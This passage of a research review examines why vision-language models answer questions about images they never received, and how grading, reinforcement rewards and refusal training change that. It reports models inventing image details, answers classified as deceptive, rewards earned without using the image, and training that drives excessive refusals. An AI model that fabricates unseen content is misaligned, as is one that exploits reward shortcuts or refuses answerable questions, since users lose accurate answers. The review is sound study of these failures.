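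Responses to wrong images also vary more than a single rule for filling the gap would suggest. The smallest Qwen2.5-VL model produced mirages for 73.9% of black images, 37.5% of wrong images of the same kind and 23.7% of unrelated ones. For most of the wrong images, it either flagged the problem or described the actual image. Ahmed and colleagues then trained models on such inputs with refusals as the target responses, which tests whether supplying the missing examples is enough.

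### An imagined picture or a habit of text

If a model's expectations match the training data, averaging its answers over the likely images gives P(answer | question), exactly the probabilities that a model would learn from the text alone. A model that imagines a picture of the Moon can therefore give the same answers at the same rates as one that only associates "celestial object" with "the Moon". Even a detailed description of craters doesn't show that the model imagined a picture, since a language model can write one without anything resembling an image inside it.

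In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen3-VL model with 32 billion parameters. They propose two mechanisms for answers about images that were never supplied. The model may form a false visual representation and answer from it (a "spurious image"), or it may answer from patterns in the question without forming one ("textual bias").

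They first asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said without the image that it could not answer. They repeated this with four paraphrases of each question and looked for pairs of wordings that produced different labels. They then tested whether a probe could predict the label from the model's activations while the image was present. For comparison, they tested whether a simple classifier could predict it from the words of the response.

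| | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe accuracy, Qwen3-VL | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Accuracy from the words alone, Qwen3-VL | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| Share of mirage-like cases that seemed to need the image | 98% | 58% | 50% |
| Average help from the question text, Ovis | −0.41 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

The last row is the change in the log probability of the correct answer when the model gets the real question instead of just "What is the answer?". On VQA-RAD, the real question made the correct answer less likely, and a separate model, GPT-5-mini, classified nearly all of the mirage-like cases as ones where a person would need the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore suspect that spurious images account for most of these cases on VQA-RAD and that the other two benchmarks mix both mechanisms, which would make the labels harder for a single probe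 to separate.

That inference has a gap, because the measure covers only the correct answer, and a strong textual bias towards the wrong answer would also produce a low value. A model that has learned to say "no" to most questions about fractures would have a low value whenever the correct answer is "yes", even with no internal image involved. If the two-mechanism account is right, the labels should also be easier to predict once questions that need the image are separated from those that don't. Ben-Levi and colleagues tried this on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, and accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. They reply that people and models may need the image for different questions, which is reasonable, but they offered this explanation after the result.

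The labels are also uncertain. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, because a model that outputs "mouse" for a desk both with and without the photograph may still have detected the mouse. One kind of probe reached 96% on VQA-RAD with Qwen, but some of that accuracy may be circular. The probe used the difference between the activations over the model's responses with and without the image, and the researchers had assigned the labels by comparing the same two responses.

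Ben-Levi and colleagues call the two mechanisms a hypothesis and say their evidence is correlational. Researchers could test the hypothesis by finding a direction in the activations that seems to represent an imagined feature, such as a fracture, and removing that direction while leaving the question unchanged. If the model then stopped reporting the fracture but still answered questions that require only the text, the case for a separate spurious-image mechanism would be much stronger.

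## Grading and rewards that make guessing pay

A model asked about a photograph it never received may still pick the right answer from a list of options, and most tests will give it full marks. If it says the photograph is missing, it scores nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading is why hallucinations persist in finished models, and that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable.

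### Errors that come from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues compare generating true statements with a task that is in some sense easier, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements to be judged come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can act as the judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. In its simplest form, the result is:

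share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own statements clear the probability threshold and how often statements from the training distribution do. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

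Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data. Nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the judge can do no better than a coin toss. The formula then gives an error rate close to 2 × 0.5, or 100%, which is about the same as guessing at random among 365 dates.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such questions are using a method from Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once approximates the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a well-calibrated model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts terms from this bound that shrink as the data grow. In this example, the minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is 7.7% with a million training examples and 18.9% with a billion.

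This theorem doesn't transfer directly to photographs. Almost every photograph appears only once in training, but a model can usually answer questions about it using learned patterns, whereas it can't work out a person's birthday that way. Another result in the paper fits images better. A model that uses only the previous two words cannot tell whether "was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind", so it will be wrong at least half the time if both are equally common. The same would be true of a vision-language model asked which way a dog faces if it had identical vectors for dogs facing left and right.

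Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database, and responds "I don't know" when it finds none, makes no false statements. It would be poorly calibrated in the sense above, but a finished model doesn't have to stay calibrated. The pretraining argument therefore explains where errors come from, but not why later training fails to replace them with refusals.

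### What a guess is worth

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −k for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can expect:

score for answering = p − k × (1 − p)

Most tests set k at 0, so any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 on average. With a penalty of 1, it earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and the model should decline. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at t/(1 − t):

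| Confidence needed | Penalty for an error | Blind guess among four | 60% chance of being right | 95% chance of being right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.00 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.50 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

Figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) show that the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in text, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead. If each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini averages −0.51 per question and the newer model −0.04, which is still slightly below the 0 it would get by declining every question.

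Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric a refusal could still score below an answer containing a hallucination. They argue that adding more hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold and its penalty in the instructions of established tests, so that a model can adjust to each one.

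The text of a question about an image may reveal so much that a moderate penalty for wrong answers hardly deters guessing. In Asadi and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 49.2% of five-option medical questions correctly without the images. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1, those answers would average −0.016 points, almost the same as the 0 points for declining every question.

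### Objections to the grading argument

A benchmark score affects a model only if developers train the model with a similar reward or use the scores to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues' survey covers benchmark grading, not how companies train models, so it supports their causal claim only indirectly. The reinforcement learning experiments described below provide more direct evidence.

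The incentive to guess is also weak when a guess is almost certain to be wrong. Gemini 3 Pro invented the number on a licence plate when the photograph was missing, even though such a guess has practically no chance of earning a point. The chance of earning a point can't explain these cases by itself, though a habit of guessing learned on multiple-choice questions might carry over to them.

Penalties also help only if a model can estimate its chance of being right. In Ding and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-VL2's claims of certainty were a poor guide to whether it was right. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing this ability by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different stated confidence thresholds, but leave open whether existing models would pass.

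*Innovation* (2026) raises a more basic problem with an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. The framework defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the training distribution, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this by defining valid statements separately from the training data. But that paper still treats every response as valid, wrong or a refusal, which is crude for questions about images, where a hedged answer such as "a small wader, possibly a dunlin" may be the most useful response.

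### Image tests that leave no room to decline

The prompt for those medical questions gave models no way to decline. MM-UPD, a benchmark that Miyai and colleagues presented in 2025 for a task called Unsolvable Problem Detection, does reward declining. It pairs solvable questions with unsolvable ones, and its dual accuracy counts a pair only if the model answers the solvable question correctly and declines the unsolvable one. A model that answers 80% of the solvable questions correctly but declines half of the unsolvable ones, at random, scores about 40%.

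Dual accuracy discourages answers beyond the extrinsic boundary but still encourages guesses beyond the intrinsic one. If a model recognises that a question is solvable but cannot determine the answer, declining gets no credit, while a guess might complete the pair.

Another approach is to offer "none of the above" as an option and limit how many correct answers a system may lose by using it. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, trained a probe on the scores that a small Qwen2.5-VL model gives to the possible first tokens of its answer. When the probe rejects an answer, a fixed rule replaces it with "none of the above". With losses of correct answers limited to 0.5% during calibration, the system declined 74.05% of unanswerable questions and lost eight correct answers. A competing method, CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, declined 64.65% and lost 62, though it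 also corrected 41 errors. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals produced more correct refusals than Zhang's system but lost more correct answers.

Prompt wording can also change how often a model declines to answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), replacing a standard instruction about abstaining with an extreme one raised the abstention rate from 0.5% to 21.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 3.0% to 23.0% for GPT-5. How often these models answer therefore depends at least partly on their instructions, which supports stating the scoring rule openly.

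### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

Reinforcement learning can make right-or-wrong grading part of training. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

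In *Ground What You See*, Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects hallucination in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Higher scores are better on all four tests in the table. VideoHallucer and POPE measure resistance to hallucination, MathVista tests mathematics with pictures, and MMVU tests expert knowledge about videos.

| Version | VideoHallucer | POPE | MathVista | MMVU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
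| Original model | 46.5 | 84.4 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.5 | 82.2 | 54.7 | 62.7 |
| Plain GRPO | 42.3 | 83.6 | 69.3 | 62.1 |
| GRPO with Pan and colleagues' changes | 50.8 | 88.7 | 69.4 | 65.6 |

Plain GRPO improved reasoning scores but made hallucination somewhat worse. Pan and colleagues blame inaccurate or irrelevant visual reasoning, too little variety in the answers the model generates, and interference between training examples.

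The model builds its reasoning on its first description of the image, so if that description mentions the wrong object, later steps can follow logically and still reach a false answer. Pan and colleagues therefore made the model first plan where to look and then write a caption. A separate language model received only the caption and the question. If it answered correctly, the first model received an extra reward. This encourages informative captions, although the second model could sometimes answer correctly from the question alone.

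Training can make a model overconfident when its responses to a question earn too little variety of reward. Questions it already answers correctly mostly strengthen its existing answers, while questions it almost always gets wrong provide few successes to learn from. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the model is right with probability p, the variance of the reward is p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. Pan and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question and trained on the half of the questions with the highest variance.

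Interference occurs when training a model on one example changes its answer to an unrelated one. Pan and colleagues estimated this by comparing the directions in which different examples push the final layer. They added a training term that separates examples whose directions are too similar and draws together those whose directions are too different.

All three changes helped. The VideoHallucer score fell from 50.8 to 47.6 without the planning and caption stages, to 49.4 when training used all the questions, and to 48.3 without the interference term. These comparisons measure how well the remedies work, but they don't identify what caused the original decline. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered both hallucination scores, and it lowered POPE by more than GRPO did. Part of the decline may therefore come from something the two methods share, such as the training data.

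The reward can also be too easy to earn without using the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improves vision-language scores even when training includes no visual information. In its main experiment, the question never named the target, so the model had to find it in the image. Training on these scenes raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the target from 42.5% to 87.5% on new, denser scenes. Training on blank grey images produced almost none of this gain.

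Adding a caption that gave away the answer to each training question reduced the gain by nearly two thirds, even though the images and the reward stayed the same. This is close to the test that Ahmed and colleagues' account of mirages needs, because it changes how much the text reveals. It suggests that a model learns to use the image when it can't earn the reward any other way. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows a possible result of training in which the model can earn the reward without using the image. Its reinforcement-trained model answered a question wrongly with the image and correctly without it, though one example can't show how often this happens.

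### Rewarding refusals

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward so that refusing was better than being wrong. Correct answers earned 1, refusals 0 and wrong answers −1. They compared this with a two-valued reward that gave −1 to refusals as well as errors. The effect on refusals depends on the rest of the group, as these examples with four sampled answers show:

| Group of answers | Advantage of refusing, two-valued reward | Advantage of refusing, three-valued reward |
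| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 wrong, 1 refusal | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 refusal | −0.58 | 0.30 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong, 1 refusal | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| 3 correct, 1 refusal | −1.73 | −1.73 |

With three reward values, GRPO training favours refusing when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. This is the 50% threshold from Kalai and colleagues' formula, applied without the model stating its confidence.

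Wei and colleagues trained text-only models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. With retrieved documents, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right on 48.8% of test questions and wrong on 43.5%. Training with the two-valued reward led to 60.3% correct answers, 39.5% wrong ones and almost no refusals. Training with the three-valued reward led to 56.6% correct answers, 19.4% wrong ones and 24.0% refusals.

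These refusals were selective. The refusing model's rate of correct answers was 3.7 points lower than that of the model trained with the two-valued reward, while its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 14 points of correct answers and only about 9 points of wrong ones. The two-valued result is also good evidence for the incentive argument, since changing only the reward almost eliminated refusals.

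The reward for refusing also sets how cautious the model becomes. When a correct answer earns 1 and an error −1, a refusal worth a points makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of (1 + a)/2:

| Reward for refusing | Confidence needed | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

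Wei and colleagues conclude that a training reward of 0 for refusals gives the best balance, but their main score also gives refusals 0 points. If refusals earned half a point in the evaluation, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6, compared with 49.2 for the model trained with 0. The right reward for refusals depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

A fixed reward for refusing can teach a model to refuse too often if it starts with few correct answers. *KARL* (2026) describes how training keeps making refusals more likely when a group of answers contains only errors and refusals. Once every answer in the group is a refusal, all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from that question. TruthRL did not collapse in this way on CRAG, but it led to far more refusals on MuSiQue, a harder dataset. Without retrieval, a Qwen model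 went from 7.9% correct and 76.7% wrong to 3.6% correct and 5.3% wrong. It refused about 91% of the questions and lost more than half of its correct answers.

TruthRL and KARL deal with text questions. When an image is missing, a reward of 0 for refusing may not be enough, because a model that can guess the answer from the text more than half the time still gains by answering. The reward would have to treat refusal as the correct response. Wei and colleagues tried something similar for questions the model had never answered correctly in 256 attempts, giving refusals 1 point and everything else −1. This did not improve on the simpler reward, and they attribute the result to the model's knowledge changing during training while the labels stayed fixed. That problem does not arise with missing images, because refusal remains the correct response however much the model learns.

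### Developers' tests with missing images

OpenAI used this kind of reward for GPT-5. It removed important content from users' requests, including images, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. To test the result, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. A classifier judged 87% of o3's responses deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

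Asadi and colleagues found much higher rates for versions of GPT-5 on Phantom-0, their benchmark of questions without images. The two results need not conflict, because OpenAI's test closely resembled its training, while Phantom-0 covered 20 kinds of image. The two studies also judged responses by different criteria.

GPT-5 improved much less on AbstentionBench, a benchmark of underspecified, ill-posed and unanswerable questions that Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2025. It abstained in 53% of the cases that called for abstention (its recall), compared with 44% for o3. This suggests that learning to report a missing input carries over only partly to other kinds of unanswerable question, though those may also be harder to recognise. Because GPT-5 and o3 are both reasoning models, the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning training makes models less willing to abstain.

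The improvement on missing charts did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December, compares the next two reasoning versions on CharXiv without images. It separates prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones:

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

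OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 following the required format rather than abstaining. That fits the 35-point gap between its strict and lenient rates, but the lenient rate also rose by 20 points from GPT-5.1, which strict formats cannot explain. These figures may not be comparable with the 9% for GPT-5, because the December test measured whether a model attempted an answer. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's estimate of deception in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a broad average can improve while the response to missing images gets worse.

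OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes deception tests based on prompts typical of ordinary use. Such tests estimate how common a problem is, which depends partly on how often users forget to attach an image. The card also reports a related weakness on text-based health questions, where GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and was worse at seeking it when information might be missing. Even so, its score on criteria that physicians agreed on rose from 94.5% to 96.6%.

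## How models are trained to refuse

Most published refusal training for vision-language models uses a fixed set of examples, rather than reinforcement learning, which scores answers the model generates. The examples contain answers to the questions the model should answer and refusals for those it should decline. Deciding which questions it should decline is the hard part, because models differ in which questions they can answer correctly.

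Early datasets mostly ignored differences between models. LRV-Instruction, which Fuxiao Liu and colleagues released in 2023, added instructions about absent objects to image training data. VQAv2-IDK (2024) collected questions about photographs for which at least one annotation amounted to "I don't know". Some of these questions were merely difficult, so Wang and colleagues used only those with more than one such annotation in their own tests. R-Tuning (2024), a method for text-only models, adapted the examples to each model. It tested the model on the training questions and changed the target response to express doubt wherever the model was wrong.

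### Sorting questions by how often the model is right

One answer is a poor guide to what a model knows, because it may be a lucky guess or a slip. Newer methods therefore sample several. The full procedure is:

1. Ask the model the same question about the same image several times, with some randomness in its answers.
2. Calculate the share of correct answers, which serves as the model's confidence.
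3. Label the question known if the share is high and unknown if it is low.
4. Add questions that the image cannot answer and label them unknown.
5. Give each question a target response, or a preferred and a rejected one, and train the model on the result.

InBoL, Wang and colleagues' version, sets the limit at 80% for known questions and 20% for unknown ones, and labels everything in between mixed. The questions came from general, scientific and entity-recognition datasets, and GPT-4o generated the unanswerable ones. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model Qwen2-VL-72B changed refusal rates on three sets of unanswerable questions by less than five points, so the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o.

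Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, built Visual-Idk, a dataset of questions about facts that a model may lack. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled the question known if at least seven were correct, and unknown otherwise. The questions came from InfoSeek, which asks for encyclopaedic facts about pictured things. Song and colleagues skipped the fourth step and instead used Qwen2.5-VL to keep only questions with a clear picture, a precise answer and a need for knowledge beyond simple perception. The dataset has 20,000 training examples and 3,000 test questions, about 60% of them known.

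Under Kalai and colleagues' formula, the 70% cut-off implies a penalty of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points, for each error. A model that is right six times in ten would gain from answering if the penalty were one point, but Song and colleagues' labels train it to decline.

Using only ten samples also misclassifies many questions. If a model's true success rate on a question is 60%, it will still get at least seven out of ten right 38% of the time. If the true rate is 80%, it will get fewer than seven right 12% of the time. Adding a middle group between known and unknown makes serious mistakes rarer. If a question needs eight correct answers out of ten to count as known, one with a true rate of 50% would qualify only about 5% of the time.

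The labels also show that a model fails but not why, and more samples would not fix this. A picture that is clear to Qwen2.5-VL may still be too hard for LLaVA-1.5, the model Song and colleagues trained, so their filtering may not let them attribute failures to missing knowledge, as they argue it does. Cohen and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 often fails to recognise pictured subjects or to recall facts that it can give when it reads the subject's name. An "unknown" label can therefore mean that the model didn't recognise the bird, never learned the fact, or would have given the fact if the user had typed the bird's name, but the model is trained to refuse in the same way in each case.

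### Turning labels into training

The simplest way to use the labels is supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues do this with about 11,000 examples and call it IDK instruction tuning. They train the model to give the correct answer to known questions and to refuse unknown ones, and they leave out mixed questions.

Preference optimisation needs pairs of responses:

| Question | Chosen response | Rejected response |
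| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Unknown | Refusal | Wrong answer |
| Mixed, first pair | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| Mixed, second pair | Refusal | Wrong answer |

The first row discourages false refusals. Song and colleagues use only the first two rows, and they choose the model's most confident wrong answer as the rejected one.

For each pair, the DPO loss is:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log (π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log (π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ] )

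Here π is a response's probability under the model being trained, given the image and question, and π_ref is its probability under the frozen copy. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β scales the comparison. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves that of "dunlin". With β set to 1 for simplicity, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22.

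DPO rewards relative changes in probability, so a very unlikely refusal can become four times as likely and still almost never appear. Song and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the chosen responses, which makes refusals common before DPO begins.

Wang and colleagues' confidence-weighted DPO changes how training treats mixed questions:

loss = −[ c × f(correct over wrong) + (1 − c) × f(refusal over wrong) ]

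The function f is the log σ term from the DPO loss for that pair, and c is the share of sampled answers that were correct. If the model named the wader correctly six times in ten, the first pair gets a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. Both pairs make the wrong answer less likely, and the weights set how strongly training favours the correct answer or the refusal. For known and unknown questions, the two terms contain the same pair, so the formula reduces to ordinary DPO.

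*TIAR* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning in text-only models. The reward for refusing is 1 when every attempt at a question fails and falls to 0 when half succeed, instead of being 0 for every question.

ORPO, one of the methods that Song and colleagues tested, combines imitation with a comparison of odds:

loss = −log π(chosen) + λ × log(1 + 1/r)

r = odds(chosen) / odds(rejected), where odds = π / (1 − π)

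The first term makes the chosen response more likely in absolute terms, and the second makes it more likely relative to the rejected one. λ sets the balance between them. ORPO needs no frozen copy of the model, and neither does CPO, another preference method in the same experiments.

### Measuring refusals against simple baselines

Wang and colleagues evaluate their models with a trust score:

trust score = 2 × accuracy + refusal rate − 1

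The score equals the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so a model that refuses every question scores 0. If a model refuses a share r of questions at random, its original score is multiplied by 1 − r, on average. Comparing a trained model with this random baseline shows whether it refuses the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

The table shows the comparison for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on two benchmarks not used in its refusal training. A-OKVQA consists of questions about photographs that often require everyday knowledge, while MMMU covers college-level subjects. All figures are percentages, and the columns for wrong answers and random refusal are calculated from the published results.

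| Benchmark and version | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Trust score | Score with random refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-OKVQA, original model | 78.6 | 0 | 21.4 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| A-OKVQA, prompt allowing refusal | 56.8 | 26.2 | 17.0 | 39.7 | 42.2 |
| A-OKVQA, instruction tuning | 55.5 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 47.2 | 36.4 |
| A-OKVQA, confidence-weighted DPO | 72.2 | 17.6 | 10.1 | 62.1 | 47.0 |
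| MMMU, original model | 34.7 | 0 | 65.3 | −30.6 | −30.6 |
| MMMU, prompt allowing refusal | 32.2 | 12.9 | 54.9 | −22.7 | −26.7 |
| MMMU, instruction tuning | 15.2 | 69.7 | 15.1 | 0.1 | −9.3 |
| MMMU, confidence-weighted DPO | 19.7 | 56.7 | 23.7 | −4.0 | −13.3 |

On A-OKVQA, confidence-weighted DPO cut the error rate from 21.4% to 10.1% and lowered the share of correct answers by 6.3 points. The trust score was 15 points higher than random refusal would have given, so the refusals were clearly selective. Instruction tuning removed slightly more errors but lowered the share of correct answers by 23 points, which left the trust score lower than before training. The prompt did worse than random refusal.

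Instruction tuning produced its largest gain on MMMU, where it raised the score by almost 31 points. That brought the score to only 0.1, about what a program would get by refusing every question, and the confidence-weighted model scored below that. But the refusals were selective. After instruction tuning, the model answered about 30% of the questions and got half of those right, whereas before tuning it got 35% of all questions right. A model can therefore score near zero and still have some ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

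Another control from Wang and colleagues shows that the sampled labels matter. They trained the model to answer every answerable question correctly, including those it didn't know, and to refuse only questions the image couldn't answer. Refusals rose from 25.5% to 56.0% on BeyondVisQA, a set of unanswerable questions. But the model declined only 3.5% of A-OKVQA questions and 1.7% of MMMU questions, so learning to refuse when the image lacked the answer (the extrinsic boundary) did not teach it to refuse when it lacked the knowledge itself (the intrinsic boundary).

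With the sampled labels, refusals on BeyondVisQA reached 75.3% after instruction tuning and 67.8% after confidence-weighted DPO. On unanswerable questions from VizWiz, the collection from blind photographers, refusals rose from 9.0% to 76.0% and 70.0%, respectively. A model that always refuses would score 100% on both sets, but these results are encouraging because the same models still answered most A-OKVQA questions.

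Wang and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 questions like those in the training data. Confidence-weighted DPO raised correct answers from 46.1% to 49.1% and cut errors from about 53% to 21%. The control also reached 49.1%, so ordinary training on these datasets probably explains the rise in correct answers.

The confidence weights contributed less than the labels and pairs. The original model's trust score averaged 17.9 across four outside benchmarks. Ordinary DPO with the same pairs raised it to 26.1, and adding the weights raised it to 31.7. But ordinary DPO reached 30.1 when the mixed questions had only the pairs that favoured refusal. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the weights added only 1.3 points to ordinary DPO's 31.2.

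### What Visual-Idk training changed

Song and colleagues report the share of all test questions that a model answers correctly and the share that it correctly refuses, meaning refusals of questions labelled unknown. The sum of the two is the "truthful rate". They test each model with just the image and question (zero-shot) and with a prompt that allows refusals and includes one example of an answer and one of a refusal (few-shot). For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the results in per cent were:

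| Version | Correct, zero-shot | Correctly refused, zero-shot | Truthful, zero-shot | Correct, few-shot | Correctly refused, few-shot | Truthful, few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 | 45.5 | 12.4 | 57.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 | 27.6 | 36.8 | 64.4 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 63.1 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 58.3 | 42.8 | 24.5 | 67.3 |
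| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 66.5 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 57.9% to 67.3%, is the few-shot result for CPO. In the zero-shot test, supervised fine-tuning scored highest, at 67.1%, although the paper's text ranks ORPO first. After supervised fine-tuning, the model declined about 82% of the unknown questions but lost a quarter of its correct answers. The model trained with ORPO kept its correct answers but declined only 35% of the unknown questions.

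The truthful rate doesn't show which result is better. A model that refuses everything would score 40% on this test, because it would get credit only for the questions labelled unknown. The measure gives no credit for either a false refusal or a wrong answer, though a wrong answer is clearly worse when identifying edible mushrooms. The published table also combines false refusals with wrong answers, so readers can't calculate a trust score to compare with those of Wang and colleagues' models.

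Supervised fine-tuning appears to have suppressed knowledge without erasing it. Applying DPO to the fine-tuned model raised correct answers from 34.4% to 51.9% and lowered correct refusals from 32.7% to 5.5%. Some of the gain in correct answers may come from further training on similar questions, since the final figure is above the original model's 45.8%.

The labels also seem inconsistent with the test results. About 60% of the test questions are labelled as known, which requires at least seven correct answers out of ten. Yet the original model answered at most 45.8% of all the questions correctly, so at least 14% of the questions were labelled as known but answered incorrectly. The labelling and the test may have used different prompts or judged the answers differently. Whether a refusal counts as correct depends on these labels, so the count of correct refusals is only as reliable as they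 are.

Prompting accounts for part of the improvement. The few-shot prompt alone raised the smaller model's truthful rate by 10.3 points, and CPO then added about the same amount. The original 13-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% with the prompt, higher than the fine-tuned version with the prompt (67.3%) and the ORPO version without it (66.2%). With the prompt, the ORPO version reached 76.6%.

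### Transfer to other questions

The best evidence that this training carries over to other datasets comes from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Song and colleagues trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5 only on Visual-Idk, then tested it on equal numbers of known and unknown ScienceQA questions, using the few-shot prompt. Correct refusals rose from 25.8% to 35.7% with ORPO, while correct answers fell from 30.3% to 28.1%.

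In relative terms, the number of unknown questions the model failed to refuse fell by 41%, while correct answers fell by only 7%. If the model had just become more likely to refuse any question, we would expect the two to fall by similar proportions. The truthful rate was 63.8%, compared with 56.1% for the prompt alone and 50% for refusing every question.

Two other transfer tests are much less informative because they count every refusal as truthful, so a model that always refused would score 100%. One uses VizWiz photographs that are blurred or otherwise poor. The prompted but untrained model declined 84.3% of these questions, and supervised fine-tuning raised this to 95.6%. The other uses PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions, and the CPO version declined 93.9% of them.

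Refusal is a reasonable target for the VizWiz questions, since they are supposed to be unanswerable. PMC-VQA questions do have answers, though, and declining one that the model could have answered correctly is a false refusal. The PMC-VQA test doesn't show whether the model can distinguish the medical questions it can answer from those it can't, or has merely learned to refuse anything that looks medical. The VizWiz test doesn't show whether the model would answer questions about clear photographs from the same source. Adding questions that the model had answered correctly before training would help check both.

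### Counting the answers that training takes away

Even when accuracy barely changes, refusal training may have taken away many correct answers. It can also correct some errors, and the two effects partly cancel:

change in accuracy = share of errors corrected − share of correct answers lost

Zhang found that CLIP-UP EmbLoRA lost 62 correct answers and corrected 41 errors on 5,626 answerable MM-UPD questions, which lowered accuracy by just 0.37 points.

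Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals raised correct refusals from 54.6% to 87.5%, but it also lost 140 correct answers while correcting 33 errors. The loss is about 2.5% of the answerable questions, far less than the quarter of correct answers that Song and colleagues' fine-tuned model lost. On a separate set of 912 answerable questions about diagrams, refusal training lost four correct answers and corrected five errors.

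The difference is probably due to the kind of question. MM-UPD makes questions unsolvable by removing the correct option or mismatching the image, question or options, and a model can often detect this from the text alone. Visual-Idk requires the model to separate facts it can usually recall from facts it can't, and many of its questions fall near the boundary between the two. The loss in performance from refusal training on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to the loss on another.

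Wang et al. and Song et al. report only net changes in accuracy. Confidence-weighted DPO lowered accuracy on A-OKVQA by 6.3 points, so at least 6.3% of all questions were answered correctly before training but not after. The share is higher if training also corrected some errors.

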